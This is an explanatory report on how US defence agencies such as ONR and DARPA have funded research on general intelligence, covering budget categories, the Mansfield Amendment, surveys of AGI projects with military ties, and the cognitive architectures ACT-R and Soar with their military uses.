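# Military and naval funding of general-intelligence research, and what it means for the governance of AGI

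## How defence agencies pay for research on general intelligence

Since the 1950s the US military has paid for much of the academic research on machines meant to think as broadly as people do. The three most important agencies are the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds research for the US Navy; the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which does the same for the Air Force; and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which runs fixed-term, high-risk programmes for the whole Department of Defense (called the Department of War by the Trump administration). For decades the money went mainly to universities. Since 2025 the leading general-purpose AI companies have become defence suppliers too.

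The Rockefeller Foundation, not the military, paid for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched artificial intelligence, with a grant of $7,500, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing. But two of the participants, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, brought a theorem-proving program that the Air Force had financed almost entirely, through the think tank RAND. In 1962 ARPA, as DARPA was then called, opened a computing office, and from the 1960s through the 1990s the agency supplied most of the US funding for AI research. Other research also relied on military money. Military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s and funded most early computing projects of any kind, as the historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in Communications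 of the ACM.

### AGI, cognitive architecture and dual use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, whereas narrow AI handles one kind of task. DENDRAL, a narrow program that Stanford researchers began in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. It rivalled expert chemists on some classes of compound but could not do other kinds of task. Newell and Simon had earlier aimed for something broader with their General Problem Solver, which they first ran in 1957, largely on Air Force and ONR money. It applied one set of rules of thumb to many different puzzles and imitated how a person would solve them. The program was an early step towards AGI and still far from it, but in 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations in much less than 25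 years.

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind, including its memory, perception, decision-making and learning. Researchers add the knowledge needed for a particular task without changing the design. They have used ACT-R, an architecture that the Office of Naval Research (ONR) has funded, to model both students doing algebra and people driving cars. This is the branch of the field in which naval funders most openly support work on general intelligence. ONR (2022) described one of its programmes as a search for "computational architectures that attain human-level intelligence".

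A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military purposes, as speech recognition does. In the 1970s DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon University for work on understanding continuous speech, and two students there later founded Dragon Systems, whose dictation software became a commercial success. DARPA also supplied devices for use in Bosnia that translated spoken English phrases into Serbo-Croatian or Russian. By the late 1990s customers of the stockbroker Charles Schwab were getting share prices by telephone from a system built on DARPA technology.

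### The budget categories

The Pentagon sorts its research spending into eight codes, 6.1 to 6.8, by how close the work is to something a soldier or sailor could use. The first three matter most here. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022), a guide for congressional staff, reproduces the official definitions.

Category 6.1, basic research, is the study of fundamentals "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Category 6.2, applied research, is work on ways to meet a recognised need. It can include building rough hardware, but not developing a particular system. Category 6.3, advanced technology development, covers components and prototypes for field or simulator trials. Later categories cover realistic testing, engineering for production and upgrades to equipment already in service. A theory of how people divide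 their attention would be 6.1. A program that uses the theory to detect when a radar operator has too much to do would be 6.2, and a trial of that program aboard a ship would be 6.3.

Basic research is a small part of defence research spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) put all defence research, development, test and evaluation at $152.3 billion for fiscal year 2024, of which $21.5 billion went to the first three categories, which include basic research. Universities received $1.56 billion of basic-research money in fiscal 2022, nearly half of a total of about $3.2 billion. (The primer prints $32.18 billion, evidently a misplaced decimal point.) Even so, the Pentagon provides 46% of the federal money that universities receive for research in computer and information sciences.

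The labels are less precise than their decimal numbering suggests. According to figures reprinted by the National Research Council, applied work made up 46% of federal AI funding in 1988 without Strategic Computing, a large DARPA programme, and 69% with it. The Council says such classifications are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence. The definition of 6.1 also contains a tension, because it excludes specific applications but limits the work to fields "related to long-term national security needs".

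### One grant, from the call to the contractor

A psychologist who wants to build a computer model of how people switch between tasks would start from a broad agency announcement, a public call in which an agency lists the topics it will fund. Each topic belongs to a programme officer, usually a civilian scientist, who manages a portfolio of grants and has a large say in which proposals succeed. The U.S. Air Force urges applicants to its machine-intelligence programme to contact the officer before writing a full proposal, to discuss the state of the art, what their research would add to it and the rough cost of three to five years of work. By the time the psychologist submits a proposal, she probably knows what the officer is hoping for and may have changed her plans slightly to suit.

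The chapter of the U.S. Code headed *Research and Engineering Generally* allows the agency to pay her university through a contract, cooperative agreement or grant, and a grant is the natural choice for work like hers. The money supports doctoral students, who publish what they find. A presidential directive, NSDD-189, keeps most fundamental research open to publication. With some exceptions, the U.S. Code's *Disclosure requirements for recipients of research and development funds* requires her to state in public documents about the work how many dollars came from the Pentagon. In principle, an outsider should therefore be able to trace the research to its military funding.

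Another section of the U.S. Code requires officials above the programme officer, including the secretaries of the military departments and the director of DARPA, to manage their science programmes so that results pass to higher levels of development. So the officer might show the psychologist's model to a Navy training command, which might find 6.2 money for a program that predicts when a sonar operator will miss a signal. Her laboratory could build the program, or a defence contractor could, perhaps one that has just hired her best student. If it worked, 6.3 money could pay for adding it to a simulator.

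Each of these steps needs a new decision and budget line, and often a different recipient, so the psychologist may never hear about the later ones. The work may also stop at any step. Even 6.3 projects "do not necessarily lead to subsequent development or procurement phases", according to the Pentagon's regulation.

### Patient officers and fixed-term programmes

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) has been interested in the mind for decades. In the 1950s it helped to pay for the business school at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Simon and Newell worked on problem solving. In 2004 its *Cognitive, Neural, and Social S&T Division (Code 342)* sought "a fundamental understanding of the human mind", and in 2022 the agency was looking for architectures with human-level intelligence. An officer who likes a laboratory's work can renew its support repeatedly. The 2004 division also invited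 proposals at every stage from basic research to technology demonstration, so one office could support an idea through much of its development.

DARPA typically pays for a stated goal by a stated date, as it did in its Speech Understanding Research programme. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted a machine that could understand a vocabulary of 10,000 English words from any speaker. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, from a few speakers in a quiet room, on a restricted subject. He committed $3 million a year for five years, split among several competing groups, and planned a second five-year phase. HARPY, a Carnegie Mellon system, came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had fully settled in advance how to run the tests, some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without the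 second phase. DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984, this time with test methods that its managers and the researchers had agreed beforehand.

In the 1960s, ARPA supported well-connected groups without holding formal competitions or asking for specific deliverables, according to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM. At MIT, a project on shared computing passed about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget to AI research, with few set objectives.

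The Air Force Office of Scientific Research works more like ONR. The Air Force describes its machine-intelligence programme as basic research, ranging from models of human reasoning to methods not based on psychology, and invites risky proposals. Its stated aim is to develop intelligent machines, often teamed with people, that keep performing in the uncertain and adversarial conditions the Air Force and Space Force face.

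### The Mansfield Amendment and the stated military purpose

That habit of attaching a military purpose to basic science has a legal origin. During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the armed forces had too much influence over university research. In *Public Law 91-121* (1969), the U.S. Congress barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". This restriction, known as the Mansfield Amendment after Senator Mike Mansfield, applied only to money authorised for fiscal year 1970.

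A looser rule followed within a year. The U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 91-441* (1970), required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and left the judgement to the Secretary of Defense. The same law recorded the view of Congress that a larger share of support for basic science should pass through the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. Legislators later moved the 1970 rule into the permanent code and softened it again in the 1990s. Today a project need only be, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense or of the relevant military department, "of potential interest" to the department that pays. (Some histories, Haigh's among them, date the restriction to 1973, but the strict wording is already in the 1969 statute.)

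The strict version of the rule had some effect while it was in force. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined what had happened to government-owned equipment at projects the rule had disqualified. It reported in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* that Navy and Air Force officials planned to leave the equipment in place until someone else needed it or the institutions had clearly failed to find other funding. The National Research Council describes how some military support for basic research fell quickly, and how Roberts and his successors came under pressure to justify AI by its immediate usefulness.

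The amendment's effect on AI is less clear. By the Council's account, DARPA's funding for the three leading university laboratories hardly fell, although demands for interim reports and tangible results grew. The amendment was not the only cause, since Roberts had also begun to put AI under formal budget lines at about the same time. Membership of the main US professional group for AI nearly tripled from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, so the field as a whole was not severely short of funding. The amendment probably had a more lasting effect on how researchers and officials described the work.

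ONR's 2022 list of programmes partly shows that effect. About half of the entries on cognition and related sciences name a military user, such as Marine infantry or the staffs of combatant commands, while others, including computational neuroscience, give only a scientific or technical aim. The same list includes a programme on the agility and stealth of aquatic animals, where a biologist who studies how fish swim can find her subject. In 2004 the agency justified studying the human mind by its relevance to choosing and assigning personnel, training, and military command. Applicants have good reason to repeat such language even if they don't share the purpose or find it plausible, because someone at the agency must be able to defend the grant as one of potential military interest.

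Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Haigh sees the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. He cites Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, who claimed that Pentagon money corrupted thought less than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have. But J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, considered AI central to the agency's mission because advanced command-and-control systems would need it. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines Pentagon calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and argues that even calls for "basic" research enlist academics in military aims, whatever the academics intend.

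These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Haigh describes what researchers wanted, while Widder and colleagues describe what agencies wanted. Haigh's witnesses come from the best-treated laboratories, and a call for proposals records what an agency hopes to get. A grant's stated purpose is decent evidence of why an agency paid, but poor evidence of the researcher's motives and worse evidence of whether the military ever used the result.

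### Four rungs of military connection

"Military funding" can therefore mean anything from a psychology grant to a targeting system. We can distinguish four degrees of connection, from the loosest to the closest.

1. **Basic-research grant.** A defence agency pays for knowledge, the researchers publish it, and no military user is waiting for it. ONR supported the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and claims some of the credit for prospect theory, his Nobel-winning account of how people choose under risk.
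2. **Applied prototype.** A team builds a system with a military task in view and tries it out, but no unit relies on it. In 1966 the Stanford Research Institute set out to develop automatons that could gather information "in a hostile environment". The result was Shakey, a laboratory robot.
3. **Operational use.** Military staff use the system in their actual work, for instance in training, personnel management or translation. The phrase translators in Bosnia belong here, as does a sonar training system for which ONR's cognitive division won an award in 1996.
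4. **Weapons or command use.** The system helps to find or strike targets, or informs the decisions of commanders during operations. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, ONR took up research on decision-making under stress, and by its own account the resulting displays changed the command-and-control systems of deployed ships.

The funder's name does not determine the rung, since the same division claimed credit for both Kahneman and those displays. The budget code does not determine it either, because the code records what the money was for when an official approved it, and the rung depends on what people later did with the work. One line of research can be on different rungs at different dates, or on two at once if a laboratory keeps publishing theory while a contractor adapts an earlier version.

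A project can also skip the early stages of defence funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon relies increasingly on technology that private firms developed for commercial markets. A company that sells the armed forces a finished AI model may enter at the third or fourth stage without ever having held a defence research grant.

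## Two surveys that counted AGI projects with military ties

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation that studies threats to civilisation as a whole, made the first attempt to list all AGI projects. His *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45. A follow-up with two colleagues, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), listed 72 projects in 37 countries and found military connections at nine of them.

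The surveys covered military ties partly because Carl Shulman had raised the worry in 2009 that nations would compete to build AGI for "unchallenged economic and military dominance". Most writing about such races was theoretical, and the surveys were meant to find out who was doing the research. Both surveys are now dated. The team collected its 2020 data mainly between June and September of that year, well before the leading AI companies became Pentagon suppliers.

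### How the authors found projects

For the 2017 survey, Baum drew on 11 earlier technical reviews, eight years of the field's main journal, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists and web searches, according to GCRI's summary. In 2020 the team added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with suggestions from readers. Of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, 39 were new, and the team found 26 of those through the added methods. Most of the new entries had already existed in 2017, so the team raised its estimate for that year from 45 projects to 70.

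A project qualified if it described itself as working on AGI, or if its research aimed at something that people in the field regard as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. The team set aside another 39 ventures that advertised an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it, and suspected that some of them were using the term to attract attention.

The surveys counted a project as active if it had even one visible update, such as a paper, a blog post or a website change, within a three-year window (2018 to 2020 for the later survey). The update did not have to show progress, because the research might be private. Projects that closed during the window also counted, so the 2020 list includes Uber AI Labs, which Uber had just shut down.

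### What counted as a military connection

The authors coded each project's military ties as yes, no or unspecified. They looked for links on project websites, on the wider web and in the acknowledgements of recent papers. A project got a "yes" if it belonged to a military organisation, took military money or collaborated with a military in some other way, "however limited" the connection. A basic-research grant counted even if the military that paid for it had no clear use for the results, and a link through work unrelated to AGI counted too. The authors chose this broad test because they found so few ties that a narrower one would have been less informative.

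A "no" was much harder to get, because the project had to say that it did not work with militaries. In 2017, Baum had also allowed a "no" where he could check a whole project for links, but the team dropped that option in 2020 because they found it too difficult. As a result, two small projects at a Swedish university went from "no" to "unspecified". Facebook's CommAI project was also "unspecified", although the team found no sign that Facebook had any US defence contracts.

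These are the nine projects that got a "yes" in 2020, with the evidence that Fitzgerald and colleagues give for each.

| Project | Host | Evidence of a military tie |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Carnegie Mellon University | ONR funding; Air Force, Army and Navy bodies on its list of collaborators |
| China Brain Project | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Partnership with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences |
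| CLARION | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Funding from ONR and the Army Research Institute |
| Cyc | Cycorp, a company in Texas | $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military |
| Leabra | University of California, Davis | Funding from ONR and the Army Research Laboratory |
| LIDA | University of Memphis | Navy funding for an earlier program, IDA, that matched sailors with jobs |
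| Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence (RCBII) | Chinese Academy of Sciences | A 2018 paper written with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences |
| Sigma | University of Southern California | Funding from the Army, ONR and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research |
| Soar | University of Michigan and the company SoarTech | SoarTech's customers, among them DARPA and the research laboratories of the Army, Navy and Air Force |

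Most of these are cognitive architectures, but Cyc is a huge store of common-sense facts and rules that Doug Lenat began building in 1984 so that a computer could reason from them.

The same "yes" therefore covers a grant to model the brain and a contract to analyse terrorism. It also covers ties of very different ages. The authors support the "yes" for Cyc with a 2005 paper and the one for LIDA with a past project, and the ACT-R list of collaborators includes people who had since moved on. Yet they classified the Robot Brain Project, which began at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, as "unspecified" because that connection seemed to have lapsed. The evidence is weakest for RCBII, which got a "yes" for a single co-authored paper, although the authors generally did not treat co-authorship as a partnership elsewhere in the survey.

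### Why nine of 72 is not a rate

The survey classified only two projects as having no military ties. One was AERA, at Reykjavik University, whose leader had criticised military AI in his institute's ethics policy. The other was the Human Brain Project, a large European effort to simulate the brain, whose EU funding restricted it to civil purposes. The survey could not determine whether the remaining 61 projects had military ties.

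At least nine of the 72 AGI projects in the survey had, or had once had, a military link of some kind. The true number could be anywhere from nine to 70, because the survey could not determine whether 61 of the projects had such links. Dividing nine by 72 gives about one in eight, but this treats all 61 undetermined projects as if they had no ties. Dividing by the 11 projects with a definite answer gives 82%, which is no more believable, because projects without military ties rarely announce that they have none. The total of 72 is also a minimum, since the authors expected to have missed some projects.

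Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that many of the 61 projects probably had no military ties, since they did no military work and were not at institutions that tend to have such ties, such as US universities. That guess is reasonable for one person coding in their spare time but weaker for a start-up, because companies don't usually name their funders in print as professors do. The method was therefore better at finding military money in universities than anywhere else.

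The percentage also depends on where researchers look for projects. All nine projects with military ties were already in the 2017 survey, and they make up 27% of the 33 projects in both surveys. The 39 projects that were new in 2020 were mostly small private companies, and none had military ties. Finding more start-ups could lower the percentage further, even if no military changed what it was doing.

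Going by the individual entries in the 2020 survey, eight of the 72 projects were university projects led from the United States, and six of those eight had military ties: ACT-R, CLARION, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma and Soar. The other two, both from one research group at Temple University, were undetermined. Military support was therefore normal among these projects, which are few but whose funding was the easiest to trace.

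### The missing project of 2017

The 2020 report also gives a total of ten projects with military connections in 2017, but lists only nine: ACT-R, CLARION, DSO-CA, Icarus, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma, SNePS and Soar. Evidently, the total is right and the list omits Cyc. According to the report, three of the 2017 projects had dropped out by 2020 and two others had joined, leaving nine, which is possible only if there were ten in 2017. Seven of the nine projects on the 2020 list must therefore have had military connections in 2017, and Cyc is the only one of the seven missing from the 2017 list. The entry for Cyc also marks no change in its military code since 2017.

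The second survey describes the change from ten to nine as a small decrease in projects with military connections, but no project had given up its ties. DSO-CA, based at Singapore's main defence research agency, lapsed when its leader left. SNePS ended when its leaders retired, and the head of Icarus moved to a university in New Zealand. The number of projects with military ties in the United States fell from nine to seven because SNePS and Icarus, both academic projects, had wound down. The number in China rose from zero to two because of links to one medical academy.

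### Did the militaries shape the projects' goals?

The surveys also recorded each project's stated goals for AGI. In 2020 the most common goal was to benefit humanity, with 38 projects, followed by what the survey calls "intellectualist" goals, such as understanding the mind or building AGI for the sake of the achievement, with 26. Projects could give more than one goal. Eight of the nine projects with military ties stated intellectualist goals. The survey classed the ninth, Cyc, as humanitarian because its website said that "AI makes us humans better." No project in the survey named military advantage as a goal.

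Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that the goals of the tied projects came mainly from the projects and their host institutions, not from the militaries. The survey gives this inference some support. Twelve of its 15 academic projects stated intellectualist goals, so the tied projects' stated goals were much like those of other university projects. If military money had changed how researchers described their aims, one might expect those who took it to describe them differently from those who did not.

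But the survey could hardly have detected any military influence, because it counted only explicit statements by a project and its members, and left out those of parent organisations and other related bodies. If ONR had a detailed naval purpose for a grant, it would not have appeared in the goal data. For example, the survey classed Soar's goals as intellectualist based on the research project's website, which describes an inquiry into rationality and human cognition, although the survey notes elsewhere that SoarTech "heavily advertises military applications" on its own site.

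An agency that can choose whom to fund also has no need to change a researcher's goals. A psychologist who wants to explain human thought is already doing what ONR's basic-research programmes pay for, and she can describe her work the same way after she receives the grant. Her goals are her own, but the agency has still helped decide that her project survives and another does not. Nine cases, six of them at American universities, are too few to separate the effect of the funder from that of the host institution. The paper suggests interviewing researchers next, which would be a better test, particularly if the interviewers asked what applicants had changed to win a grant.

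The goal data do count against one simple story, in which military money turns academics into people who openly pursue AGI for military ends.

### No sign of a military race, in public

The surveys' most important finding on this subject is that nothing in the public record indicated that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. Most of the military ties were for basic research. The main exceptions were Cyc and Soar, whose military uses were largely tactical, improving what armed forces already do without transforming it.

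The sizes of the projects are also fairly good evidence that no armed force was openly running a large AGI project in 2020. None of the nine was bigger than the survey's "medium" category, roughly 15 to 30 full-time staff. The four large projects were OpenAI, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, a Swiss effort to simulate the mouse brain, and no military ran any of them.

The survey is much weaker evidence about secret projects than about open ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that a military with serious ambitions in AGI would probably classify them, and they left secret programmes out of the survey's scope. They did estimate how many ordinary projects they might be missing. Six projects that were active in 2017 became publicly visible only later, so perhaps another six were invisible in 2020. That estimate relies on start-ups that eventually launched a website, which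 a classified programme has no reason to do. They also point to open DARPA programmes on brain-like computing and autonomous systems that do not mention AGI but might be early steps towards it. They did not include these programmes in the count.

The authors found no large government projects and conclude that governments may matter mainly as regulators of private AGI research rather than as the force behind it. That was a reasonable conclusion from the projects they could see, but it holds only if those were most of the projects that existed.

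The authors also searched only in English, so they probably missed the most projects in China, where they found just five. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a later and more specialised source, maps Chinese work on "general" AI for a research centre at Georgetown University.

The limit that has mattered most since then is how the authors handled deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data. They left out projects that did only deep learning unless building AGI was an explicit goal, because there were too many to examine one by one and researchers disagreed about whether the technique could lead to AGI. They warned that if it could, the field would look substantially different from the one they described. The general-purpose models that now lead the field came from deep learning.

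The 2020 list included OpenAI and DeepMind because both said that AGI was their aim. It excluded Google Brain, another Google research group, because the authors judged that it focused on narrow AI. They also searched seven big technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, and found no AGI projects, so a defence contract with one of them could not have changed the total. Google had extensive US defence contracts at the time, but the authors thought these were unrelated to DeepMind and left DeepMind among the 61 undetermined projects, along with OpenAI.

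## The Office of Naval Research, ACT-R and Soar

ACT-R and Soar have an unusually full public record of military use for cognitive architectures with military ties, so they are good cases for studying what the armed forces got for their funding.

### What ONR says it wants

In 2004 the Office of Naval Research (ONR) assigned cognitive scientists to study the human mind and neuroscientists to look to the brain for new machine designs, including "human substitutes" such as autonomous vehicles.

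By 2016 cognitive science had a larger role in building machines. *Hybrid Neurocognitive Architectures for Human Systems Design*, an Office of Naval Research fact sheet from that year, said the agency had invested in cognitive architectures for more than 20 years. The agency wanted autonomous systems that could reason about an adversary who was also watching and acting. The fact sheet also predicted that "truly intelligent machines will have an enormous impact on the way war is conducted", at first by taking people out of harm's way.

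By 2020, the Office of Naval Research's call for proposals, *Cognitive Science for Human Machine Teaming*, included the goal of architectures with human-level intelligence. DEFTECH, a state office in North Carolina, reposted the call that year. The resulting systems were to "enhance or replace humans" and work as teammates, trainers and assistants. The current call has the same title and almost the same wording. It does not mention large language models, the technology behind chatbots, although they have transformed AI since 2020.

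Part of this apparent shift from understanding minds to building them is probably a change in what officials chose to advertise. If ONR had been funding cognitive architectures for over 20 years by 2016, it was doing so well before the 2004 statement. That statement also covered a whole division, whereas the later ones each describe a single programme.

"Human-level" is also vague. ONR names no test that would show an architecture had reached that level. Much of the programme aims to imitate people, which is different from matching their abilities, because a good model of a tired sonar operator, for example, has to miss things the operator would miss.

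The programme includes both basic and applied research. Five of the eight topics in the current call include applied work, such as software that anticipates when an operator will have too much to do. The programme officer, Thomas McKenna, also manages ONR's work on computational neuroscience and on autonomous systems inspired by biology, so he may oversee grants to both psychologists and roboticists. None of the four statements gives a budget, so the programme's ambition is much clearer than its scale.

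### How ACT-R works

John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) to explain how people think, including how long they take and where they go wrong. It stores facts, such as the usual speed of an airliner, in declarative memory, and if-then rules for what to do next, called production rules, in procedural memory.

In ACT-R, separate modules handle vision, hand movements, declarative memory and the current goal. Each module has a buffer that holds one item, and the production rules can respond only to what is in the buffers. On every cycle, ACT-R looks for rules whose conditions match. If several match, it adds some random noise to their estimated usefulness and picks the one with the highest result, and only that rule fires. *ACT-R in the military* (Loykens, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology,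 puts a cycle at about 50 milliseconds of simulated time.

Anderson's group modelled a sailor who watches incoming aircraft on a display and has to identify each one and judge its intent. A much simplified run might start with "identify this aircraft" in the goal buffer. A rule matching this goal moves the simulated eyes to the speed readout. Once the speed is in the visual buffer, a second rule searches declarative memory for a type of aircraft that flies at that speed. When memory returns the type, a third rule presses the key for "airliner". Because only one rule can fire at a time, a slow retrieval from memory delays everything that depends on it.

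How slow the retrieval is depends on the fact's activation. The main component, base-level activation, reflects how recently and how often the person has used the fact:

$$B=\ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-d}\right)$$

Here *t<sub>j</sub>* is the time since the *j*th use and *d* is the rate of decay, which modellers usually set at 0.5. If the sailor used the fact about airliner speeds 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago, the three terms are 1, 0.316 and 0.1. They add up to 1.416, and the natural logarithm of that is about 0.35. The most recent use accounts for 71% of the sum.

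Now suppose the sailor spends a minute on the radio. The same three uses are then 61, 70 and 160 seconds old, the sum has fallen to 0.327, and *B* is about −1.12. In ACT-R, retrieval time is proportional to *e*<sup>−*A*</sup>, where total activation *A* is *B* plus a boost from context and some noise. Ignoring those two additions, the sailor now takes 4.3 times as long to remember the fact.

The sailor may also fail to remember it at all. The probability of success is

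$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\tau-A)/s}}$$

where *τ* is a threshold and *s* sets the amount of noise. With *τ* at −1 and *s* at 0.4, values chosen here for illustration, the minute on the radio cuts the chance of success from 97% to 43%. A fact that the sailor has used every day for years would hardly suffer, because one more minute makes little difference to the age of all those earlier uses.

The "Rational" in the name comes from Anderson's argument that such forgetting is sensible, because the odds that a person will need a piece of information again fall with time in roughly the same way.

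### What a navy can do with a model that forgets

A model like this lets designers test a display on a simulated operator before paying anyone to build it. If the simulated operator regularly forgets an aircraft's identity while answering the radio, the designers can keep the identity on the screen. In the 2016 fact sheet, the Office of Naval Research described this as a cheap way to explore new naval displays and wrote that such work was under way. This work counts as an applied prototype, the second rung on the four-rung ladder of military connection, unless a ship's crew received one of the displays.

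The other main use is teaching. An ACT-R tutor has a model of the student, with rules for correct steps and rules for common mistakes. It works out which rule probably produced each of the student's steps and gives a hint if that rule is a mistaken one. ONR counts the use of such tutors in the Pentagon's schools for military families as its most notable success with architectures. This is operational use, the third rung, because a defence organisation relied on the software in its everyday work. That work was teaching children, so reaching this rung can be a poor indicator of harm.

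Loykens searched four databases for US military uses of ACT-R. The 44 results shrank to six relevant papers, which describe four applications:

- **Ship handling.** Naval officers practise manoeuvres such as docking in a simulator, the Conning Officer Virtual Environment, while an expert watches and comments. To build an automatic tutor, researchers studied the instructors' comments and tracked the head movements of experts, who kept switching between the view outside and the ship's instruments. The tutor could then prompt a student who did not switch often enough.
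- **Aircraft recognition.** Soldiers learn to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Researchers used ACT-R to simulate students and find out which features of a tutor helped them most.
- **Intelligence analysis.** The Army Research Laboratory modelled how a novice analyst judges the value of a report from the reliability of its source, graded A to E, and the likely truth of its content, graded 1 to 5. The model's judgements were similar to those of human analysts.
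- **Robot supervision.** Volunteers played an officer who manages two robots looking for explosives along a convoy's route, with limited bandwidth and time. Researchers then built an ACT-R model of the officer.

All four belong on the second rung by Loykens's account. Officers trained in the ship simulator, but the ACT-R tutor was still a research project.

The robot study also has a weakness common in this kind of evidence. The researchers adjusted the model's parameters until its results were close to the volunteers'. This shows that ACT-R can reproduce the behaviour, but not that it would have predicted it. To predict when the next operator will make a mistake, a navy needs a model whose parameters the researchers fixed before they saw the data.

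Six is a small number of papers for such an established architecture. Loykens could not obtain three others in time, and armed forces don't publish everything they use, so the true number of applications is surely higher. Still, nothing in the thesis suggests that a US military unit depended on ACT-R for operations.

### How Soar decides and learns

In the early 1980s Allen Newell returned to the idea behind the General Problem Solver, this time with two of his students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. They called the new architecture Soar, and Laird later led its development at the University of Michigan.

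Soar also uses production rules, but all the rules that match fire at once. In each cycle, new information from the senses enters working memory. Matching rules then interpret the situation, propose "operators" (possible next actions, physical or mental) and create preferences among them. A fixed procedure uses these preferences to select a single operator, and this step is the bottleneck. Further rules carry out the operator, any resulting commands go to the body or the simulator, and the cycle starts again.

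Sometimes the preferences do not settle which action to take. Suppose a simulated fighter pilot is escorting a bomber when an enemy aircraft appears at a distance. One rule proposes chasing it, another proposes staying with the bomber, and no rule ranks the two. This is called an impasse in Soar. The program sets up a subgoal to break the tie and works on it with the same machinery it uses for everything else. It might simulate each choice a few steps ahead and find that the chase leaves the bomber exposed. It then has a reason to prefer staying, and the original decision can go ahead.

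Soar can then learn from the episode by "chunking". It traces which facts the result depended on, perhaps the escort order and the enemy's distance, and compiles them into a new rule to prefer staying when it is escorting an aircraft and the enemy is that far away. The next time this happens, the rule fires without an impasse or any need to look ahead.

Chunking can produce a faulty rule if the trace misses a condition. If the conclusion also depended on the bomber being slow, a rule without that condition will fire when the pilot is escorting a fast aircraft and give bad advice. Soar's developers worked on this problem for decades. The project's *Publications* list includes a 2022 dissertation by Mazin Assanie on how an architecture can learn rules that are both general and correct.

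### TacAir-Soar flies an exercise

Soar's best-known military application is TacAir-Soar, a set of simulated pilots that groups at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began building in 1992. Navy pilots trained partly against computer-controlled aircraft in simulators, and the training was more useful if the opponents behaved like people. Early versions of TacAir-Soar fought expert human pilots in limited simulated combat. DARPA then funded the work under its Synthetic Theater of War programme, which aimed to simulate whole battles across many linked computers.

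*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar could fly most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. Its simulated pilots broke complex missions down into smaller goals, kept track of what was happening around them, coordinated with people and with other simulated forces, and accepted new orders in flight. In the programme's 1997 exercise, which ran continuously for 48 hours, TacAir-Soar flew every US fixed-wing aircraft, on roughly 700 missions.

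It needed more than 5,000 production rules to do so. People wrote these rules by hand, based on what military pilots told them, rather than relying on chunking to produce them. Jones and colleagues say the innovation was mainly in scale and integration. Soar supplied a general way to make decisions, but nearly all of the competence was specific to military flying, and someone who wanted a simulated ship's captain would have had to write most of the rules again. Even a general architecture that works very well is therefore some distance from a general intelligence.

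Besides the exercise, TacAir-Soar was used at a simulation laboratory at Oceana Naval Air Station in Virginia and at an Air Force research site in Mesa, Arizona. The aircraft it shot down were all simulated. Jones and colleagues were assessing a system they had built themselves, and flying every mission does not show that the human trainees learned more from it than from simpler opponents. Still, it is the clearest case on the public record of ACT-R or Soar doing a demanding military job at full scale.

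### Modelling the people in a kill chain

A later project looked at using Soar to model the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. The Navy had a program for evaluating its tactics and equipment, the Naval Simulation System, but it left out the thinking of the people involved. *Applying the SOAR Architecture to Model Cognitive Functions in a Kill Chain* (Zhao, 2016) proposed using Soar to add that thinking. The Office of the Chief of Naval Operations sponsored the work, which was done at the Naval Postgraduate School.

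Zhao planned to use Soar's production rules to represent how watch-standers and tactical decision-makers deal with conflicting or ambiguous information when they have very little time. The model would later connect to the Naval Simulation System so the Navy could see how human judgement and overload affected a simulated engagement. Zhao also hoped the research might improve future automated decision aids for people in combat.

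This proposal shows only what the Navy was willing to pay for, but some work did follow. The Soar list includes a 2017 master's thesis from the school by Emily Mooren on combat identification, the task of deciding whether a contact is friendly or hostile, and a paper she wrote with Zhao and Nate Derbinsky the same year. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through rewards for good choices. By 2021 Zhao and others were using Soar to simulate military-style logistics.

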